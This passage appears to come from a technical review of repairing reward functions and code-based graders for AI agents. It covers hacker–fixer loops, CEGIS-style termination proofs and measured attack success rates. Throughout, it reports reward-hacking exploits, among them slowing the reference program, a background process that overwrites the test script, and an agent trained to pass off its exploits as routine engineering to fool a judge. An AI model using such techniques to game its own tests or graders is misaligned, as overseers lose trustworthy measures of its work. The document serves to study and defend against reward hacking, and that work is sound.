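Random noise is easier to handle than a consistent misunderstanding, though. The 6,241 pandemic comparisons in one round involve only 158 trajectories, each of which appears in 79 pairs, so independent errors largely cancel. A person who misunderstands one trajectory will probably misjudge it in most of its pairs, and those errors will not cancel. However, a person would not need to answer all 6,241 questions, since ranking the 158 trajectories once would settle them. At a minute per question, answering them all would take about 104 hours, while the ranking would take perhaps a day.

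People may also judge by a different criterion than the simulated answers, which compare total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that human choices more closely follow regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. They used total reward because regret took too much computation to calculate in these environments.

The closest evidence from real people is a study by Cao and colleagues, in which five volunteers answered 400 questions about a robot opening a window. The robot with a corrected starting reward learned faster and succeeded more often than one that learned its reward from scratch. However, the screen showed the cumulative reward of each segment, which may have influenced the answers. The starting reward was also incomplete rather than exploitable, with no significant loophole.

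A loophole in the reward can also mislead the judge. The sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, but this didn't affect the simulated judge because it used the true return. A person watching the same screen as the agent would see nine watered tomatoes and might well prefer the run that ends at the sprinkler. PBRR would then treat that pair of runs as correctly ranked and try to keep the reward for both unchanged.

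## Repairing graders written as code

A grader written as code typically gives a language-model agent a reward of 1 or 0. It is in some ways easier to repair than a neural network, because another language model can read the code, edit single lines and rerun the grader on an old submission without training anything. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the files and software for one task. Most tasks also come with a reference solution that the agent does not see.

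### How many tasks are exploitable

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, audited 1,860 command-line agent tasks from five benchmarks. They told frontier models to pass each grader without doing the task, and ran more than 40,000 attempts. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report that 409 of the 1,860 tasks (22%) are exploitable. In June, Zhong and colleagues had reported 323 of 1,968 (16%), a total that includes 108 duplicates because some of the benchmarks overlap. Both papers report 3,632 successful exploits, and all 86 additional tasks belong to the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks, so the increase probably comes from a different way of counting tasks, not from new attacks.

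The audit counts tasks that a model could exploit when told to, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheat unprompted. The count also depends on the attacker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 tasks in which an agent fixes a bug in a real software project. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited 22.4% of them, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 57.8% on average over three runs. A task counted as exploitable only if a passing fix behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs. Some of these differences may be harmless. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers Sonnet 5.5's figure to 21.8%.

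This comparison matters because an attacker sometimes solves the task by accident. When Rajan withheld the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the model's passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

Some flaws affect a whole benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for weaknesses in the infrastructure that a benchmark's tasks share. The system reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

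### Attack, patch and check

One exploitable task often has several unrelated loopholes. In an example from both audits, models passed a task about setting up a virtual display in three ways, each of which faked a different part of the set-up. Closing one loophole would leave the other two open, so Zhong and colleagues repeat the search after every patch. Their hacker–fixer loop gives three roles to language models:

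1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It has up to three attempts per round and sees summaries of those that failed.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits the grader or the container to block it.
3. The solver attempts the patched task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. If not, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The next round attacks the patched grader, for up to ten rounds.

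This is a form of CEGIS. Let $G(y)$ be the grader's reward for a submission $y$, and let $C(y)$ be 1 if the submission really does the task and 0 if it doesn't. Repair looks for a grader that satisfies

$$\exists G \;\; \forall y : \; G(y) = C(y).$$

A grader $G$ can disagree with $C$ in two ways. It has a loophole if $G(y) = 1$ and $C(y) = 0$ for some submission $y$, and it is too strict if $G(y) = 0$ and $C(y) = 1$ for some $y$. SKETCH's checker catches both kinds of error at once, but grader repair has no formula for $C$, so it needs a separate search for each kind. Without the solver, a fixer could block every attack by making the grader reject all submissions.

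| Part of CEGIS | Grader repair |
|---|---|
| Synthesiser | The fixer |
| Candidate | The patched grader and container |
| Checker | The hacker for loopholes, the solver for excessive strictness |
| Counterexample | A submission that passes without doing the task, or an honest one that fails |
| Specification | The written instruction, as a model interprets it |

The hacker and the solver can each show that a grader is flawed, but neither can prove it correct. The loop also lacks CEGIS's rule that each candidate must fit every counterexample found so far. Neither version requires rerunning earlier exploits before accepting a patch, so a patch could reopen an old loophole that a later attack would have to find again.

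Because the hacker is a prompted model, no round needs a training run. Zeng and colleagues estimate the cost at $1.45 per Terminal Bench task, excluding some unmetered calls. However, a few prompted attempts may miss a loophole that an agent would find over thousands of training episodes. The loop also skips any task that the solver cannot do before repair begins. Zhong and colleagues dropped 23 of 100 Terminal Bench tasks for this reason, so the hardest tasks keep their original graders.

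### Helping a weak attacker find more

Designers want to use today's models to harden graders against stronger future models. In the two papers, the weaker model had several advantages, and removing any of them allowed more later attacks to get past the grader.

The most direct way to find exploits is to let the hacker read the grader's code, which agents in training normally can't see. In KernelBench, for example, agents write programs for graphics processors and earn reward for running faster than a reference program. On one task, the hacker noticed that slowing down the reference would also raise the score. It exploited this twice, while a model that could not see the code never did so in 49 attempts.

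Sharing patches saves fixers from solving the same problem repeatedly. Zhong and colleagues gave their fixers a common repository for general defences because their KernelBench tasks all use the same grading code. By the end, the first task's grader contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Zeng and colleagues had their KernelBench fixers share written notes instead, including notes on rejected patches. Sharing should help less where graders have little code in common.

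In the June version, the grader ran in the container the agent had just used, so it depended on programs the agent could have altered. Zeng and colleagues run the grader in a fresh container and copy in only the output files on a list. Their system builds this list by running the reference solution and recording which files change. The list initially includes more files than necessary, and the fixer can shorten it in a patch.

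A grader that has to run the agent's own code needs more protection than a separate container. In KernelBench, that code could interfere with the clock timing it, so Zeng and colleagues also moved the timing into a separate process. A stronger model still made one repaired grader undercount the work being done.

### What over-tight patches cost

In their KernelBench run, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save time. That solution did not use the standard method of submitting a custom program shown in the task instructions, so the check did not detect when the fixers blocked this method along with the exploits. At rounds 5, 8 and 13, honest passes fell to 0% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 98%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (from 90%).

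In round 11, the share of honest solutions that passed briefly recovered, to 94% for Gemini and 22% for Opus. A fixer had tested its own work with a more typical solution, found the problem and narrowed the defence. Over the next two rounds, the fixer reimported the broad version from other tasks through the shared repository. Requiring every patch to accept a stored list of honest solutions would have prevented this.

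After the loop ended, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer one honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks, which restored the pass rate for honest solutions to 98% and 92% at the last round without letting any of the test attacks succeed again. The strictness they removed was therefore not needed to block those attacks.

Using a model as the solver reduced the damage on Terminal Bench, but honest passes still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task on debugging a statistical model, the fixer added tests that compared intermediate results with a reference. These tests caught agents that faked success, but they also rejected agents that had changed the method in a reasonable way. Zhong and colleagues then used a model judge to remove passes that looked like hidden cheating, which the new grader should reject. The drop was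 still 10.5 percentage points.

Running a patched grader on a single honest attempt is a weak test of whether the patch wrongly rejects honest solutions. If a patch rejects 10% of the honest solutions that the previous grader accepted, this test will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Ten such patches in a row would leave only about 35% of the originally accepted honest solutions passing.

Repaired graders also rejected more honest attempts when the search for exploits was more thorough. In Zhong and colleagues' Terminal Bench experiments, the original graders passed 79.2% of honest attempts. After repair, the pass rate was 77.0% when the hacker couldn't read the grader, 72.6% when it could but patches weren't shared, and 64.8% when it could and patches were shared. Finding more exploits leads to more patches, and each patch can wrongly reject honest work.

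People also write graders that are too strict. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, although the benchmark's makers had reviewed and attacked the tasks before release. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instruction and the grader disagreed. One grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, a requirement the instruction never mentioned. Repairing the benchmark raised some agents' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

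### Three checks before accepting a patch

Zeng and colleagues' loop accepts a patch only if it passes three checks:

- In patch review, a model compares the old and new versions and blocks changes that remove real checks, hide the tests or alter what counts as finishing the task.
- In replay, every stored good solution has to pass the new grader.
- In a fresh solve, a model that has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution attempts the task. If it succeeds, its solution joins the stored ones where possible.

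The fixer receives the reason for any rejection and can try again. Replay works like the CEGIS list of counterexamples, but uses stored honest solutions. If a patch rejects 10% of honest solutions, one honest attempt has a 10% chance of exposing it, while eleven stored solutions have a 69% chance, provided that they are as varied as the solutions agents will submit later.

Stored solutions may not be enough to test a patch to a grader. In an image classification task, the patched grader accepted all eleven stored solutions, but the patch had left a file off the list of outputs to copy. None of the stored solutions needed that file, but a fresh solution did, and it failed. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept the new defences.

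| Benchmark and checks | Model attempting the tasks | Honest passes before | Honest passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, one reference solution (Zhong and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, one honest attempt per patch (Zhong and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% | 65.2% |
| Terminal Bench, no checks (Zeng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 71.2% |
| Terminal Bench, all but replay (Zeng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 87.6% |
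| Terminal Bench, all three checks (Zeng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| SETA, all three checks (Zeng and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 84.5% |

The checks clearly work as a set, but how much each one contributes is less certain. The Terminal Bench figures from Zeng and colleagues are based on about 306 attempts each, so the gap between 87.6% and 91.2% is about eleven attempts and could be chance. Removing patch review or the fresh solve did not lower honest passes. The last row of the table is also concerning, because SETA consists of automatically generated tasks of the kind that companies use for training. On SETA, Gemini scored eight percentage points lower with the repaired graders, despite all three checks.

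Running the code is a much more reliable way to check a repair than asking a model. Rajan asked a model to write new tests that would block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the correct solution. In one version of the experiment, a model judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later kept only tests that the correct solution passed and the wrong one failed. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that a public training set had accepted as correct.

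Human review can be more careful, but it is slow. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours per task. Whenever they edited an instruction, a second engineer solved the task from the new text alone, and the edit went ahead only if that solution passed. Rajan still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the finished benchmark.

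### Tasks that no patch can fix

Sometimes a grader can't distinguish honest work from dishonest work. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks exactly like ordinary deletion.

Let $o(y)$ be everything the grader can observe about a submission $y$. If an honest submission $y$ and a dishonest one $y'$ give $o(y) = o(y')$, then every grader that depends only on $o$ gives both the same reward. A patch can only accept both or reject both, so more rounds of repair won't help. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need an evaluation set-up that lets the grader observe more.

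The same problem can arise whenever an instruction requires a particular method but the grader checks only the result. In another audited task, the agent was supposed to find suspicious web addresses by monitoring network traffic. Some agents instead read the addresses in the program's source code and wrote the same report. The grader could not detect this by checking the report, but it might by checking a record of the agent's commands. The designer could also decide that the method doesn't matter and change the instruction.

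Other tasks could be repaired in principle but are not worth saving. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of 731 tasks. In some, the tests depended on incidental details of the reference solution, and adding those details to the instruction would have revealed the answer. In others, the tests left much of the task unchecked, and the engineers had decided not to write new ones. Wang and colleagues also limited their find-and-patch loop to four benchmarks they considered free of "fatal design flaws".

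### Repair during training

Zeng and colleagues left repair during reinforcement learning for future work. A month later, Lu, Mao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 256 programming tasks while a larger model patched the graders (*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, 2026). The agent in training replaces the prompted hacker, so the loop finds the exploits that this agent learns.

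When a passing submission looks suspicious, the system leaves the submission's reward unchanged and sends the task for repair. Lu and colleagues avoided a penalty because it can teach an agent to fool the judge, as it did in Wong and colleagues' experiments. In a comparison run with such a penalty, the agent learned to describe its exploits as routine engineering and cheated about as much as with no defence.

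A patch takes effect only if the instruction stays the same, the suspicious submission now fails, and the reference solution and stored good solutions still pass. The second condition is the exploit replay that the hacker–fixer loops lack. The conditions also protect against false alarms. If the suspicious submission was honest and the tests treat all correct solutions alike, no patch can make that submission fail while the reference passes. Lu and colleagues recorded 448 false alarms, and every resulting patch failed the conditions.

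The assumption about correct solutions is important, though. In the June KernelBench run, the graders began rejecting a common honest method while the reference solution still passed. A false alarm about a submission using that method could have led to a harmful patch, unless a stored solution used the method too.

Without defence, 36.9% of submissions across training were exploits. With repair during training and patches copied between similar tasks, 0.06% were. Lu and colleagues then tested the trained models on 120 new tasks with unrepaired graders. The table gives the share of these tasks that each model genuinely solved at least once in eight attempts. The model trained without repair solved 21.7%.

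| | Each patch stays with its own task | Patches copied to similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repair before training only | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training | 44.2% | 46.7% |

Repair before training fixed only nine tasks when patches were not copied to other tasks, because the untrained model had found few of the loopholes. Copying the patches raised the number to 192. Either repair during training or copying was enough to prevent widespread cheating, and the differences among the three successful versions are small enough to be due to chance.

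Lu and colleagues needed a different kind of search for 32 further tasks, where the grader was well protected but checked only two or three examples. Agents found formulas that fitted only those examples. The researchers generated new inputs and compared the outputs of several passing submissions. If the outputs disagreed, at least one submission was wrong, and the repair model could add a test with the right answer from the reference solution. Exploits fell from 22.3% of submissions to 2.1%.

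These results come from one training run per version, a small model and short Python tasks. The researchers had built the loopholes into the main set of tasks in eight standard forms, which makes patches unusually easy to copy. They had also trained the starting model on 3,000 examples of cheating.

They also tried starting the repairs late, with a model that had already learned to cheat. Exploits on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. But on new tasks with unrepaired graders, 85.7% of the model's attempts were still exploits at the end of training.

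## When the loop is guaranteed to stop

The hacker–fixer loops stop because their designers cap the number of rounds, for example at ten, so the grader may still be unsound when the loop ends. Other loops run until no counterexample is left, and some of these provably finish in a finite number of rounds. The proofs depend on the class of candidates, the range of configurations and which counterexample the search returns.

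### Finitely many candidates

The loop must end if there are finitely many candidate rewards and every counterexample permanently rules out at least one. It either finds a reward with no counterexample or runs out of candidates, in which case none of them is adequate. The same argument works for finitely many configurations if each repair removes every failure in the configuration that produced the counterexample.

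The guarantee depends on the loop ruling out candidates for good. In the boat race, a two-step checkpoint requires a step penalty of at least 0.5, while the 40-step course requires one below about 0.38. No penalty satisfies both, so a loop that keeps both counterexamples stops. If it kept only the latest one, it could alternate between 0.5 and 0.3 forever, even if those were its only two candidates.

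A loop that is guaranteed to stop can still take too long to be useful. Six weights with ten settings each give a million candidate reward functions. If each counterexample removed only one, and each training run took six hours, the loop could last almost 700 years. The worst case is even longer if each repair rules out only the recorded trajectory, because an agent with four actions and 80 steps has about $10^{48}$ possible action sequences.

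A good counterexample rules out many candidates at once. Jha and Seshia show that a loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension of the class, which is the number a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest target. They also prove that finding the shortest sufficient list is NP-hard. In the earlier example of $ax^2 + bx + c = x + x$, the loop used the inputs 0, 1 and 2, but 0 and 7 would have been enough. The checker could have returned 7 in the first round, since $3x^2 + x$ equals 154 at $x = 7$ instead of 14.

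### Whether better counterexamples help

An infinite class of candidates offers no such guarantee. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) ask whether the loop could solve more problems if the checker chose its counterexamples more carefully. They represent a program by the set of whole numbers it accepts. The learner gradually receives every number in the target set, and a counterexample is a number in the learner's candidate but not in the target. The loop succeeds if it settles on the target after finitely many examples. Success does not require detecting that the loop has settled, so it is a weaker condition than stopping.

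One of their examples is a square of grid points with corners at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The learner starts with the whole grid as its candidate. A checker that always returns the counterexample nearest the centre might give $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, which determine all four sides. An arbitrary counterexample such as $(0,1000)$ seems much less useful.

Even so, minimal counterexamples add no power. A learner that receives the counterexample 1,000 can submit each smaller number in its candidate, in increasing order, as a one-member set. The first number the checker rejects is the minimal counterexample. This may take a thousand extra checks. The number of checks doesn't matter in the theory, but in reward repair a check can require a training run, so a minimal counterexample could still save a lot of time.

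Jha and Seshia also considered a checker that returns only counterexamples smaller than some positive example the learner has received. This resembles testing a system by making small changes to runs known to be good. Suppose the target is the set of all numbers from 0 to an unknown limit. Every counterexample is then larger than every positive example, so the restricted checker never returns one and the learner cannot find the limit. With an ordinary checker, the learner can try {0}, then {0, 1}, and so on until the checker returns a counterexample. The previous set is then the target.

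The restriction can also help a learner with bounded memory, which keeps only its current candidate and a fixed amount of other information and so loses most of its examples. The learner can recover some of the lost information by submitting a number already known to be wrong. If the restricted checker returns no counterexample, no larger positive example has appeared so far. Jha and Seshia construct a class of sets that a learner with bounded memory can identify with this help but not with arbitrary counterexamples. With bounded memory, neither checker is more powerful than the other.

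A learner with unlimited memory can record the history itself, so the advantage disappears and restricted counterexamples are strictly weaker than unrestricted ones, as Jha and Seshia showed in their later paper. Counterexamples below a fixed size are strictly weaker whether memory is limited or unlimited. A list of failed configurations takes up little space, so a reward designer has no good reason to discard it, or to search only short courses and small variations on good runs.

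### Repair as robust optimisation

Boetius and colleagues analyse the loop for models with continuous parameters, such as neural networks. They write repair as a robust optimisation problem, meaning one whose constraint must hold for every possible input:

$$\text{minimise } J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta, x) \ge 0 \;\; \text{for all } x \in X.$$

In reward repair, $\theta$ could be the reward weights and $x$ a configuration. $J$ could measure how far the weights have moved from their original values, and $g$ could be the margin by which acceptable behaviour outscores a known exploit. There are infinitely many constraints, so the loop solves a series of finite problems. It finds the best $\theta$ for the values of $x$ listed so far, searches for the $x$ that violates the constraint most, adds it to the list and solves again.

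If no input violates the constraint, the loop stops, and its answer is then the best possible repair as well as a valid one. It was the best choice under only some of the constraints, and it turned out to satisfy them all. Whether the loop gets that far depends on the problem:

| Constraint | Inputs | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in $x$ | A polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) | Yes |
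| Continuous, and monotone in each part of $x$ | A box | Yes, if the search returns a corner whenever there is a tie |
| Given by a neural network | Unbounded | No |
| Given by a neural network | Bounded | Unknown |

The proofs for the first two rows rely on corners. The worst violation of a linear constraint over a polytope always occurs at a corner. The loop must stop because there are finitely many corners and none can be a counterexample twice, since every new candidate satisfies the constraint at all the corners already listed. This holds for any objective $J$. The same argument works for monotone constraints on a box, where it is easy to move from any worst input to an equally bad corner.

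The boat race has a constraint of this kind. With a penalty of $p$ per step, a lap of $k$ steps earns no net reward if $pk - 1 \ge 0$, which is linear in $k$. If $k$ can be anything from 2 to 4, the worst case is the corner $k = 2$. A search for the worst violation would have found this case first, and repairing it would have set the penalty to 0.5 without separate repairs for the four-step and three-step laps.

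When there are few corners, a designer can skip the loop and impose the constraint at all of them. Boetius and colleagues did this for small linear models that predict where a record sits in a database. Under the stricter of two error limits, this direct method repaired 72% of the models, while two counterexample-guided methods repaired 58% and 30%. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so the better counterexample-guided method missed an available repair for 14% of the models. The loop becomes useful again when there are more parameters, because a ten-parameter box has only 1,024 corners but a 50-parameter box has about $10^{15}$.

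For unbounded inputs, a simplified version of their counterexample has one parameter $\theta$. The objective is to minimise $\max(0, -\theta)$, and the constraint is

$$\max(0, \theta - x) + \max(0, -\theta) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every real number } x.$$

The solution is $\theta = -1$. Suppose the loop starts at $\theta = 0$, which has a better objective value. The constraint fails at $x = 0$, and $\theta = 1$ fixes that without worsening the objective. The constraint then fails at $x = 1$, which $\theta = 2$ fixes, and so on. Each repair is the best available for the counterexamples listed so far, but it moves $\theta$ further from the solution.

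The bounded case probably matters most for reward repair because most physical parameters have limits, but the 2023 paper leaves it open. The argument about corners fails for neural networks because the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change. But a diverging sequence like the one above is hard to build inside a bounded region. Boetius and Leue adapted the loop to reinforcement learning in 2024 and still warned that it is not guaranteed to end in general.

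### A penalty that never becomes large enough

The two positive results in the table assume that the search returns the worst violation, but most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues prove that stopping early can keep the loop running forever, even on a very simple problem.

In one example, a penalty $t$ must be at least $x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1, and should otherwise be as small as possible. The right answer is 1. The loop starts at 0 and raises the penalty just enough to cover each counterexample.

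| Round | Penalty tried | Counterexample returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 |

In round $N$ the counterexample is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}$. It is genuine because it always exceeds the current penalty, but it never reaches one half. The penalty therefore rises towards 0.5 and is still too small for half of all inputs, however long the loop runs. Ruling out one penalty per round would be enough to make the loop stop if the class were finite, but here the loop never stops even though each counterexample rules out infinitely many. If the verifier had returned the worst case, $x = 1$, one repair would have solved the problem.

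A designer who cannot get worst cases can overshoot. Suppose each repair sets the penalty to $x + d$ instead of $x$, for some fixed $d > 0$. The next counterexample has to exceed the new penalty, so it is more than $d$ above the previous one. The first is above 0, the second is above $d$, and the $N$th is above $(N-1)d$. None can exceed 1, so

$$(N-1)\,d < 1, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad N \le \lceil 1/d \rceil,$$

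where the brackets mean rounding up. With $d = 0.1$, the loop ends after at most ten counterexamples, whichever ones the verifier chooses. The price is a final penalty that may be up to 0.1 higher than necessary.

The same reasoning extends to other constraints. Suppose every candidate must satisfy the constraint with a margin $m$ at each listed configuration, and that for every candidate, $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between configurations. Each new counterexample must then lie more than $m/L$ from all the old ones. Only finitely many such points fit in a bounded space, so the loop ends, either with a repair or with proof that no candidate achieves the margin.

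The margin argument also covers neural networks, but the bound grows quickly with the number of parameters. If each of ten parameters runs from 0 to 1 and $m/L$ is 0.1, the bound allows up to ten billion counterexamples. A trained agent may also switch abruptly from racing to circling as the parameters change, and then no useful $L$ exists. The argument is more promising for constraints on recorded trajectories, whose returns often change smoothly with the reward weights and physical parameters.

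Early exit caused no trouble for Boetius and colleagues, who repaired image classifiers, aircraft collision-avoidance networks and two other kinds of small model. Searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took longer, and on the image and aircraft networks the early-exit verifier was usually faster overall. Searching for the worst violation may be the better choice for reward repair. When each round requires hours of training, a slower search that saves even one round can shorten the total time.

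### Guarantees for methods that repair rewards

Zhou and Li prove that counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning always stops and returns a safe policy, provided it starts with one. That policy comes at least as close to the expert's feature totals as the starting policy did.

The proof holds even if the counterexamples never run out, because the algorithm stops once $k$, the weight on imitating the expert, has almost reached its lower bound. With the settings used in the experiments, this takes at most about 17 unsafe policies in a row. Each new safe policy raises the lower bound by at least 0.000005, so the bound can rise at most 200,000 times before it reaches 1. Once the bound reaches 1, the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning, which has its own convergence proof.

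Multiplying these limits gives a maximum of about three million rounds. Zhou and Li capped their experiments at 50 rounds, and the run with the strictest cart-pole limit reached that cap. Their safety guarantee is more useful than their termination guarantee because every policy the algorithm keeps has already passed the model checker.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues bound the cumulative regret of preference-based repair, which is the total return lost over $T$ rounds compared with always using the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The designer cannot tell from the bound when it is safe to stop.

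The bound also rests on the strong assumptions that the true return of a trajectory is a linear function of known features and that the judge's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the environment's dynamics are unknown, the bound also grows with the number of states and actions. It contains another factor that rises exponentially with the largest return the assumptions allow. This factor is about 150 for a return of 5 and 22,000 for a return of 10. The bound may therefore provide no guarantee for a designer who can run only a few rounds.

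The bound applies to a version of the algorithm that checks whether comparing a different pair of policies would be more informative. The main experiments use a version without this check, so their good results support the method but are not evidence for the theorem.

A different theorem applies to the algorithm without the check. If the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem requires a judge that makes no errors, compares trajectories by regret (how far their decisions fell short of the best ones), and compares every trajectory that one policy can produce with every trajectory that the other can. The repaired reward must also agree with all the judge's answers. The experiments used noisy answers based on total return, so they did not meet these conditions either.

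The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will converge, and its conclusion is only that the policy will be no worse than the reference policy. That conclusion is weak when the reference is an untrained network, although the method still matched or beat competing methods in experiments with such a reference.

### No useful proxy is safe for every pair of policies

A designer might hope for a stronger stopping point, a reward under which no improvement in proxy return can ever lower the true return. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy unhackable. They prove that, over all stochastic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true objective does or be trivial, giving every policy the same return. (The true objective could also be the trivial one, but then there is nothing to repair.)

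The proof is short when policies may flip a coin at the start to choose between two plans. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. A mixture can follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, both of the mixture's returns rise from their minimum to their maximum, so any policy $\pi$ has the same return as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$ under the proxy and at some $\lambda = \beta$ under the true reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher return than $\pi$ under one reward and a lower return under the other, which would make the proxy hackable. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to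 policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

The cleaning robot example shows why randomness matters. The true objective is again the number of rooms cleaned, but this time the proxy omits only the kitchen. If the robot's plan is fixed, the proxy is unhackable, because any plan that raises the proxy cleans at least one more room outside the kitchen, which makes up for skipping the kitchen. But a robot that can act randomly might clean only the attic, and only on half of all days. The proxy gives this plan an average of 0.5 and gives cleaning only the kitchen 0, while their true values are 0.5 and 1.

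Restricting attention to near-optimal policies or to almost deterministic ones doesn't avoid the problem. But for any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, such as the set of all deterministic policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists. This existence result is no reason to think that a designer's proxy, or a repaired one, will be of this kind.

This means that a repair loop that treats every misranked pair of stochastic policies as a counterexample cannot finish until it has recovered the true objective's entire ranking. The result does not rule out a reward whose near-optimal policies all meet a stated requirement. Such a reward may misrank two boats that both finish the race, but that is harmless if the designer only requires finishing. Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring pairs whose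 true returns differ by less than some tolerance.

### Stopping without being correct

A loop that uses a falsifier often stops sooner than one that uses a verifier, because it also stops when the search misses a counterexample. A falsifier that never found anything would end every loop in the first round. The proofs that the loop terminates for robust optimisation and that its final answer is valid both assume a complete search, meaning one that finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

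Boetius and colleagues observed the difference on the image classifiers. They first searched with a falsifier about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and used the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more. The verifier often found further counterexamples instead of confirming that the network was correct, and the network needed several more repairs. The combination was still much faster than using a verifier alone, so a falsifier is a good way to find most of the counterexamples even where a proof is possible.

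In the penalty problem, suppose a falsifier tries ten random values of $x$ in each round, and the loop raises the penalty to the largest value that fails. This loop stops with probability 1, but always at a penalty that is too low, because every value it tries is below 1. At a penalty of 0.9, for instance, all ten values pass in 35% of rounds, although a tenth of all inputs still fail.

With an overshoot of 0.1, however, a single value above 0.9 is enough to push the penalty past 1, and the first round alone has a 65% chance of producing one. The loop will therefore usually end with a penalty that works for every input, but the designer can't confirm this from the final round, which has no counterexamples either way.

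## How often repaired rewards fail on fresh counterexamples

When a repair loop ends, the designer still doesn't know how often a different search would succeed. Finding out takes fresh counterexamples, meaning ones that come from an attacker, training run or configuration that the loop did not use. There are four ways to look for them:

- attack the repaired reward with a new attacker, such as a stronger model
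- train a new agent on it from scratch
- train for longer than the loop did
- use it in new configurations.

Almost all the published numbers come from tests with new attackers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried new training runs and longer training. Lu and colleagues tested new configurations, but their test evaluates the trained agent more than the repaired graders. No published study appears to have run all four tests on the same repaired reward.

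### Stronger attackers

Tests with new attackers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that earn full reward without doing the task. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to repair graders in their hacker–fixer loop. They then attacked the repaired graders with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read them. On KernelBench, the attacker made 49 attempts without help and 133 with a description of one of 15 published exploits. An attack counted as successful if the grader reported at least a twelvefold speed-up.

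Success fell from 76% to 0% without hints and from 62% to 0% with them, but the fall was not steady.

| Round | No hints | With hints | No hints, before relaxing | With hints, before relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 76% | 62% | – | – |
| 2 | 2% | 17% | – | – |
| 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 5% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns of results are for graders with the over-strict checks relaxed. The unrelaxed round-5 grader rejected every honest solution and also blocked nearly every attack. Once relaxed, it was much weaker than the round-2 grader, and the remaining defences were not enough until round 8. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in only 2% of its unaided attacks on the relaxed round-5 grader, so a designer who tested with Opus alone would probably have missed the problem.

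Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the grader. They argue that this is fair because an attacker with no access and no feedback would submit the same programs to any version. That holds for a one-off attack, but an agent in training gets feedback from every reward and can adapt. The result also comes from a single task's grader, although the other KernelBench tasks use the same grading code. By the $3/N$ rule, 49 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%. The loop's own attacker, which could read the grader for most of the run, was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds.

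On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the attacker's success rate fell after repair from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with them. Some of the solutions counted as attacks in the runs without hints were legitimate, and when these are excluded, the rate fell from 31.5% to 12.7%. With hints, the attacker tried eight published exploits on each task, and at least one still worked on 92% of the repaired tasks. The most successful exploit, a background process that waits for the test script and overwrites it, worked 87% of the time before repair and 73% after.

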